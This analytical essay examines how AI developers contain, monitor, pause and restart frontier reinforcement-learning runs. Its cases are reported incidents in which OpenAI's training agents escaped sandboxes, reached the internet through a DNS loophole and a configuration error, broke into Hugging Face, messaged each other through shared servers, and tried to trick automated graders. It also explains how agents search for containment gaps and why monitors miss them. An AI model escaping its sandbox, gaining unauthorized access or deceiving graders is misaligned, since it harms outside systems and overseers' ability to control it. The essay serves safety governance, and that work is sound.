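Testing at a larger scale realistically requires agents as testers, which OpenAI used that autumn. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the agents' findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Agents had already done all three in July. Each repair changes the system, so tests run before it no longer count towards the total.

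The operator needs to test the monitor on the recorded incident, and can reduce the problem of hindsight by splitting the record. For example, OpenAI could tune a monitor on the events of May and June and test it on those of July. The test should continue until somebody pauses a run. On 27 June the alert worked but the run carried on, so it would make sense to send the recorded alerts to a shift that doesn't know it is a drill.

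The last condition is a small run. Probing at OpenAI rose as training went on, so a small run should have fewer rollouts per step but the same number of steps. Even then, it may miss behaviour that depends on agents finding each other. A fleet of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so cutting it from 10,000 agents to 1,000 reduces the number of pairs from about 50 million to about 500,000. The operator can partly make up for this by planting notes from imaginary agents and seeing which agents answer, but the full-size run will still create conditions that the small run did not test, so it should grow in stages.

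### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI was much more cautious after the attack on Hugging Face, though it had to stop a second time.

| Date (2026) | Stopped or on hold | Running again |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | ExploitGym; frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Fairly soon, a more limited way of running code |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run; many workloads involving hacking or the upcoming model Astra | Training of models intended for release, after a two-week pause |
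| 26 August | The largest planned run | Some research workloads, slowly |
| Late September | Training of the most capable models | – |
| 23 October | Internet access during frontier training | Frontier training |

During the first pause, OpenAI went through its workloads one at a time. Each had to meet conditions on its sandbox, network access, instructions, monitoring and review, and even lower-risk hacking evaluations were not cleared automatically. OpenAI applied the strictest conditions to Astra because, as its *Path to Astra* explains, the model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

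OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This is reasonable, because that work produces the evidence for later decisions. But it isn't necessarily the safest work to restart, since researchers who study misbehaviour often need to run the models that misbehave.

The company held back its largest run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training. These will determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run, or waits until the next run to correct it.

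The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that compromising one workload or service would not be enough to get out. The checks before the first restart had missed something, because either a single error defeated those controls or OpenAI ran a capable model before its protection was ready.

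Training resumed about three and a half weeks after OpenAI announced the pause. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models no longer get internet access during training, which makes the sealed stage of the earlier ladder permanent. This should help a great deal if the tasks can still be solved offline. It is unclear whether the run on hold since August was among those that resumed.

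Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the first pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time. A good list of restart conditions is therefore of limited use if the people applying it rush.

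### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

Stopping should be quick and need only one person. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also stops the models if the system goes down. A fleet that starts 3 million sandboxes a day starts about 1,200 in that time. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, however, and on 19 July responders took more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping the evaluations.

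Restarting should take longer and need agreement from people outside the team that owns the run. That team bears most of the cost of a pause, in missed deadlines and idle machines, while strangers bear much of the cost of a break-in. It is also likely to have an innocent explanation for the alert already. But nobody else knows the run as well, so the team should prepare the evidence and let others judge it. One workable division is:

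| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Pause a run | Software, or any one person on shift |
| Restart a small sealed run | The owning team and a safety engineer from outside it |
| Restart at full size or restore outside access | Senior people outside the team, each with a veto |
| Waive a restart condition | A board committee, in writing |

After the July incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In its September guidelines, it went further and asked for a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI is applying the idea before deployment, and admits that its documents can't yet match the rigour of those in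 aviation or nuclear power.

According to 卜, a second person looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A newly discovered problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

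Three vetoes may offer less protection than they seem to, because the reviewers all read the same safety case and an omission that misleads one will probably mislead the others. If each reviewer independently missed half of all unsafe restarts, one in eight would get past all three. With a shared safety case, the figure could be much closer to one in two. Two of the three reviewers also work mainly in research. The dissent report may therefore be more useful than the third veto, especially if its writer works outside the team and can read the raw logs.

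The guidelines also make the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and count both in their performance reviews. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI intends this to make training teams push for safety themselves. It could also tempt a leader to classify fewer events as incidents. OpenAI also wants logs that nobody can alter and an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, both of which reduce that temptation.

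All these people still work for the company. Internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee get access to the safety case, but they are not listed among those with a veto. In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI calling for mandatory independent auditing and oversight. An outside auditor would need only enough access to check that the tests in the safety case took place, not the power to restart anything.

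### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Even a well-judged restart can fail if everything starts at once. On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services stopped accepting requests because of a fault in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is allowed. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, traces the fault to code for extra quota checks that Google released on 29 May and that stayed inactive until a policy change two weeks later.

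Google had released the code region by region, but no region ran the faulty part, so the staged release did not test it. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* quotes Google's admission that the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag. The program crashed because a policy change contained blank fields. Like CrowdStrike, Google had staged the code but not the data that triggered the crash, and its systems copied that data around the world within seconds.

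According to Google's own report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, engineers were at work within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had an off switch ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying it after 40, so for half an hour they knew the cause but couldn't yet stop the crashes everywhere.

Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, a problem Google calls a "herd effect". The worst-hit region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, and Google had to limit how quickly new copies started there.

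A rollout fleet could easily do the same to its package server. Suppose a job restarts 32,000 rollouts at once, each sends one request, and the server handles 500 a second. If requests time out after ten seconds, 5,000 succeed and 27,000 fail, and most of the rollouts whose requests failed probably try again immediately. If the job spread the restarts over ten minutes, the server would receive only about 53 requests a second.

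BestHub, in a summary of Google's report, lists randomized exponential backoff as the missing safeguard. A program using it waits a random time before retrying, and the maximum wait doubles after each failure. An operator needs both this and a gradual start, because an overloaded server can set off the same probing as a missing tool. A rushed restart could therefore recreate the conditions that led to the stop.

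As one remedy, Google planned to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. This would be wrong for training. If a permission check breaks in a fleet that has just restarted after an incident, the agents should lose access until somebody repairs the check.

### Whether the rules treat training as deployment

OpenAI wrote its September guidelines for itself. The law could require something similar, but many legal duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and a training run comes before that.

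The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. The escaped agents' attack on Hugging Face does not seem to fit that definition, because nobody intended the agents to do it.

There are two arguments against applying the exemption. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. And one of the two models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The exemption is harder to claim for Sol than for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. A rule based on market entry therefore restricts the research model less, even though it did most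 of the damage.

The European Commission may soon have to take a position. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the Commission has raised questions about how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

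California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act depends less on the stage a model has reached. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but its definition of catastrophic risk also covers development and internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Act doesn't settle whether a training rollout counts as internal use.

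Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to fall well short of that.

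The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its agents tried to trick automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. The duty to report could depend on whether a grader counts as monitoring. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly a day after making the connection, so the gap in the law did little harm this time.

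The companies' own frameworks mostly keep training separate from deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. It relies mainly on containment for research, and calls for alignment testing and close monitoring for internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to show how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules, states only that risk assessment "may" take place during development. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments in September 2025, but that extension does not itself cover training.

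### Should deployment duties cover training?

The argument for extending product duties to training is that the people harmed have the same interest in protection whether or not the model is on sale. Agents in training also tend to have fewer safeguards than products do, so it seems odd to impose stricter duties on products.

The practical objection is that a model in training changes constantly. If the law required approval for every new version, a learner that updates every half hour would need 48 approvals a day. Most of them would concern rollouts that can't affect anyone, and small university projects would face the same paperwork as the largest companies. Strict duties could also lead companies that fear penalties to run fewer useful tests, such as evaluations with lowered safeguards.

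These are good reasons not to copy the rules for product releases, but they don't justify a full exemption. The duties could depend on what the rollouts can reach. A run that can contact outside systems would need a safety case and a named person who answers for it. It would need a new safety case whenever its access changed or evidence undermined the old one. A run sealed off from outside systems would need neither a safety case nor a named person, which would give companies a reason to seal their training.

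OpenAI believed its July sandboxes were sealed, so a rule that relied on the operator's description would have exempted the runs in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Somebody independent would have to test whether the sandboxes were sealed before a large run could be exempted, and operators would have to report any unauthorized access to an outsider's system, whether or not anyone was injured and whatever stage the model had reached.

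## How far the evidence from service outages carries over

Whether lawmakers or companies write the rules for training, they will probably borrow practices that web companies developed for their own services. Much of the case for those practices so far rests on six outages, at CrowdStrike, AWS, Cloudflare, Facebook, GitLab and Google Cloud. These outages show what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often failures happen or how well safeguards work.

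### What a published postmortem can show

A company usually publishes a postmortem because an outage was too big to keep quiet. When a canary stops a bad release, there is no outage and normally no public account. Suppose canaries catch 95 of a company's 100 bad releases. Outsiders read only about the other five and could easily conclude that canaries don't work. To judge whether they work, outsiders would need to know how many changes the company released with and without a canary, and how many outages followed in each case. Postmortems don't normally include these numbers.

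Canaries are also relevant to only three of the six outages. New data or settings triggered the failures at CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Google Cloud, and a canary could have tested those changes. The AWS outage began with a clash between automated programs, Facebook's with a maintenance command, and GitLab's with an engineer's mistaken deletion. None of these was a new release that a canary could have tested.

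The operator knows the most about an outage, but it also has customers and regulators to reassure. Even a detailed account can leave basic points unclear. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Elsewhere in the report, it credits a similar reduction to Codex, its coding product. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI tested both products or described one test in two ways.

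Reports of incidents with agents also lack totals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, so such incidents are unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI. But without the number of runs that ended harmlessly, nobody outside these companies can work out how often they happen.

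The team behind Google's canary service struggled to measure the service's value because, as Davidovič and Beyer explain, nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. The team considered ignoring some failed canaries to see what damage the releases did, but the results would have been hard to interpret because many factors, including luck, affect the size of an outage. Instead, engineers searched large postmortems for outages that the service could have prevented with an extra feature. If the feature would have prevented a $10 million outage, they valued it at $10 million.

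Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They add that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more postmortems. They give no figures for this comparison, and careful teams may be more likely to adopt canaries.

A training operator could run the experiment that Google's team rejected. The operator can take a checkpoint that failed its canary test, deploy it across the whole fleet in a sealed replica, and count the harmful actions that stopping it would have prevented. Doing this for 20 failed checkpoints would give better evidence than another 20 postmortems.

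### Studies of many incidents

*Failures and Fixes* (2020) notes that academics had not widely studied incidents or how engineers respond to them. Since then, some researchers have begun to count. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers services that run AI models for customers, which are probably the closest ordinary relatives of a rollout fleet. It sorts incidents by how engineers ended them:

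| Remedy | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Return to earlier code or an earlier library | 8.9% |
| Undo a change of settings | 6.3% |
| Switch a feature on or off | 7.6% |
| Raise a limit, such as a timeout | 5.4% |

The first two are rollbacks, and together they ended 15.2% of incidents. In one case, the fine-tuning code no longer worked with the inference code, so engineers restored an older version of the inference code for users in certain regions.

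One in seven may seem low given how much engineers' advice emphasizes rollback. But rollback makes sense only when a recent change caused the trouble, and the figures don't show how often engineers tried it without success. The figures also cover errors and outages, not models that misbehave.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing and fixing cloud incidents, describes the usual order of work as detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, with engineers choosing the remedy once they know the cause. A training operator would do better to follow Hilton and roll back before looking for the cause.

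### Gandalf's record at Microsoft

The best measurements of an automated release check come from Gandalf, which Microsoft uses on its Azure cloud. Azure releases pass through three test environments before they reach customers, then spread region by region. Gandalf monitors for failures and checks whether they match any current release in time and place. If the damage looks serious, Gandalf stops the release. A fast check covers the hour before and after each deployment and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

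*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports its system's precision and recall in 2018 for two kinds of software. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is normally the share of real faults that the system caught.

| | Software on the machines that host customers | Services that manage the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 155 critical failures caught | More than 1,200 regional deployments |
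| Precision | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Stated recall | 100% | 99.8% |
| Known misses | No high-impact outages | 2 |

The recall figures are less impressive than they look. For the services that manage the cloud, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and it missed 2 real faults. By the usual definition, its recall was therefore

37 / (37 + 2) = 94.9%.

The stated 99.8% matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a fault (about 1,198 of 1,200), which is a much easier standard to meet than the share of real faults caught. With only 39 real faults in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. The 100% in the other column means no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through.

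Li and colleagues also report that 99.2% of suspicious releases stopped before reaching production. That figure leaves out any bad release that Gandalf never flagged. All but one of them worked at Microsoft, and they give no count of outages before Gandalf for comparison. Still, 37 of 39 is a good result, and much better evidence than a postmortem because it includes the releases that went well.

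Precision depends on how common faults are. In this sample, about one deployment in 31 was faulty, and Gandalf raised a false alarm on about 0.17% of the good ones. At that rate, a check on 48 new versions of the weights a day would wrongly stop one about every 12 days, which is easily tolerable. But a monitor with the same false-alarm rate that read 3 million individual rollouts a day would raise about 5,200 false alarms. If 30 of those rollouts were harmful, only about one alarm in 180 would be real. Gandalf's record is therefore encouraging for checks on new weights or tools, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would pick out individual harmful rollouts.

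One of its two misses happened because logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty program reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. Harmful agent actions can also look ordinary, as when OpenAI's agents wrote notes using a login everyone shared.

Gandalf also relied on engineers to specify which failures mattered. In a test on data from early 2019, recall fell by 73.2% when Li and colleagues removed the adjustments that engineers had made for new kinds of fault. A training operator who installed a similar system without specifying what counted as harm would probably get much worse results than Microsoft did.

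People sometimes overruled Gandalf when it had correctly blocked an update. In one case, it blocked an update in the canary stage, but the release manager let the update through because the team was sure its work hadn't caused the failures. Gandalf blocked it again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found the fault. Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's engineers have also ignored failed canaries and released broken software. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they let the evaluation continue. Microsoft had a second chance to catch the fault because the update still had to pass another test stage. An operator may not get a second chance after a break-in, which is another reason to leave the final decision to someone outside the team.

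### A policy can look for gaps

A trained policy may try another route when its first one fails, which doesn't happen with an ordinary software fault. Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes out of a sandbox and ten of them are open. A fault that sends traffic down one route at random has a 1% chance of letting it out. An agent that tries 50 different routes at random has about a 40% chance of escaping, and a group of agents that shares results and tries all 1,000 is certain to escape.

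Now suppose the operator closes nine of the ten gaps. The chance falls to 0.1% for the fault and 5% for the lone agent, but the group still always gets out. Closing most of the gaps greatly reduces the risk from accidents but may not reduce the risk from agents that search together.

OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. Agents found a new way out two days after OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, and another escape followed in September. The improvements OpenAI had made since the Hugging Face attack were not enough, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model got out through a loophole in DNS.

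Containment still works despite this difference if the operator removes whole classes of route, for example by giving sandboxes no connection to any machine that can reach the internet. It works less well if the operator relies on repairing a long list of individual flaws. A canary's clean record is somewhat less useful, because it covers only the routes that agents have tried so far, and one newly discovered route can make it obsolete.

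Stopping the model still works, but the stop control needs as much testing as the sandbox. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, far quicker than its response in July. The automatic shutdown then failed, Forkast reports, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Rollback helps only if the model was less likely to search with the earlier weights.

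### Copies of one policy fail together

Copies of an ordinary program also fail together, as when CrowdStrike's bad update crashed millions of computers. But a web company can leave most of its cells on the old version while it tries the new one. A training fleet normally runs the same or nearly the same weights everywhere, so dividing it into ten cells doesn't produce ten independent policies.

On 17 June, agents were already exchanging messages on a second copy of OpenAI's package server, while the first message board was still in use. The habit could have spread from the first server or arisen separately, but in either case having a second server did not prevent it.

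Statisticians have a rough correction for samples whose members tend to behave alike. If *n* rollouts run in cells of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between two rollouts in the same cell, the sample is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent rollouts. For rare harms, *ρ* is close to the chance that a second rollout in the cell goes wrong given that the first one has. Take a day's canary of 30,000 rollouts in cells of 1,000, and let *ρ* be just 0.01. The canary is then worth about 2,700 independent rollouts, and a clean day bounds the harmful rate below roughly one in 900 instead of one in 10,000. More than 90% of the agents active on OpenAI's message board during the attack joined in, so 0.01 may be very optimistic when agents can communicate.

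Cells and fleet-wide quotas remain useful. Cells limit what each failure can reach, although they don't make agents less likely to attempt harm. Operators need to be able to stop every cell, because a tendency that shows up in one is probably present in the others.

### Training aims at change

The owner of a web service generally wants each new version to behave like the last, apart from a few intended improvements, and release checks take this as their starting point. Microsoft's Gandalf, for instance, discounts a failure if the same kind occurred before the release, since the release probably didn't cause it. Removing this rule lowered Gandalf's precision by 8.7%. In training, though, a check with the same rule could discount a growing tendency to probe because earlier versions of the model had occasionally probed too.

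Reinforcement learning is meant to change behaviour, so an alarm triggered by any change in the policy's behaviour would go off constantly. An unusual approach to a task may also be what the designers want. OpenAI points out that finding a hidden shortcut can be desirable, which makes it hard to distinguish cleverness from cheating during training.

Fixed limits on actions carry over well despite this difference. For example, an agent should not use a stranger's password, however much its general problem-solving has changed. Stopping a training run is easier than stopping a service, because no customer depends on it. Rollback has a greater downside in training, because it discards the learning that the run was for.

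### Harm that outlasts the fault

In most outages, damage builds up for as long as the fault lasts. A service that fails 200 requests a second fails 720,000 in an hour. If engineers roll it back after ten minutes, it fails 120,000, so the rollback prevents five-sixths of the hour's damage.

Evidence about faster recovery from service outages carries over less well than evidence about preventing them, because recovery can't undo some of the harm an agent does. If an agent publishes a password in the first second, the password is public whether the operator acts after ten minutes or an hour. Outages can also do permanent harm, as when GitLab lost data.

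Containment, quotas and holding messages for review carry over best, because they work before an action takes effect. A canary release lowers the number of irreversible acts but doesn't make any of them less serious.

### Whether a sealed sandbox makes staging needless

Critics could reasonably say that these safeguards are unnecessary if the sandbox has no way out, and they are right about a small run on a disconnected machine.

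A large training platform is harder to seal and keep sealed. Engineers add tasks and tools, replace servers and change settings, and any of these changes can open a way out. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several changes over days or weeks that seem unrelated. Its testing agents found ways out even of the offline world it built for its frontier training. The operator therefore needs to release changes to the sandbox in stages, even if the weights inside it can change freely.

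Sealing the sandbox also protects people only during training. An agent that learns to cheat there may keep cheating when the company connects it to customers' systems. Canaries and monitoring inside the sandbox can reveal such habits early, when nobody outside is at risk.

### The cost in speed and realism

Safeguards have slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI writes that meeting its new standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and Axios reports that it delayed the release of Astra. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about five and a half weeks in total.

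Monitoring may eventually delay training more than the pauses did. If running the agents took all the computing power in a training run, and the company had none to spare, OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20% would stretch a 100-day run to 120 days. At that rate, monitoring would add as much time as both pauses did after about 190 days of training. The real slowdown should be smaller, because the learner also uses computing power and doesn't need this kind of monitoring.

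Automation can recover some of the time. Gandalf cut deployment times across Azure by more than half, mainly because engineers no longer had to settle every suspicious failure by email and collect approvals. This result compares automatic checks with slow manual ones, so it doesn't show that automatic checks are faster than no checks. But a company that already asks several people to approve each new tool or task might well save time by automating the checks.

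The best reply to the cost objection is to spend in proportion to the risk. A mathematics task without tools needs little more than a sealed container, while a task that sends messages to real people needs nearly every safeguard. Some loss of realism seems unavoidable, though the results of Apple's web agent suggest the loss can be small, at least for browsing. It could be larger for tasks that depend on how people respond.

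### Intrusion defence and biosafety as rival models

Intrusion defence may seem a better model than site reliability engineering, because security teams already plan for opponents who search for gaps. It does fit the July attack better. The lessons OpenAI drew from the attack are mostly standard security advice, such as giving each program as little access as possible and never relying on a single control.

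But unlike a defender facing an intruder, a training operator creates the agents, wants them to succeed at their tasks, and can read their reasoning or rerun them from a checkpoint. Intrusion defence also offers little guidance on introducing 48 new versions of the weights a day. And security tools need careful releases too, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. It makes most sense to design the boundaries as a security team would and to manage changes within them as a reliability team would.

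Laboratories choose a level of containment that suits the danger of a pathogen before they begin work on it. AI companies could usefully copy this practice of deciding on containment before the first experiment, but a policy can become more dangerous during the run. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A training run needs an initial containment level and regular tests to check whether it should be raised.

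The safety case comes from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI finds the rigour of those fields hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. Developers can still use a safety case to explain why a training run should be safe, with canary results and stop drills as part of the evidence, so it can be used alongside staged release.

### Whether safer policies are the real remedy

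A weak sandbox would matter much less if agents didn't try to break into servers. Some evidence supports working on the policy first. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing a model's internal use after several incidents and turning the failures into tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. The large effect of production instructions on ExploitGym also supports this approach.

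OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so a remedy applied only at the end of training can't protect anyone during the run. OpenAI now plans to add more examples about unauthorized access and destructive actions to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. This could lower the rate of harmful actions before the first rollout, though reinforcement learning may then reward such actions.

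Safer policies and better containment also multiply each other's effect. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 attempts something harmful, which makes 300 attempts a day in a fleet that runs 3 million rollouts daily. Either safety training that cuts the rate a hundredfold or containment that stops 99% of attempts would leave three a day. Together they would leave 0.03 a day, or about one a month. The combined figure would be higher if the agents that still attempt harm after safety training are also the most skilled at escaping containment, which is quite possible. OpenAI improved both after its long-running model misbehaved, and it also rebuilt its monitoring around whole trajectories.

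### Ranking the four practices

The table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they limit harm to outsiders during training. In a ranking for ordinary services, canaries would probably come first.

| Practice | Evidence from services | Evidence from agents | Strength for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Containment | AWS's regional boundary mostly held, but hidden dependencies crossed it | OpenAI's network controls blocked one escape on 9 July, then a shared server let the agent out | Strong that it limits harm; much weaker that a particular boundary will hold |
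| 2. Stopping | Cloudflare lost hours to diagnosis, and Facebook couldn't reach its own controls | Much of the internal damage at OpenAI on 19 July came after the alert; automatic shutdown failed in September | Fairly strong for later harm; none for acts already complete |
| 3. Canaries | Gandalf caught 37 of 39 faults in one sample | Cursor tests each checkpoint, but mainly for quality | Good for frequent faults; weak for rare or newly discovered harms |
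| 4. Rollback | It ended 15.2% of incidents in AI cloud services | Wong and colleagues prevented cheating in three small repeated runs | Moderate for weights; weak for effects on outsiders |
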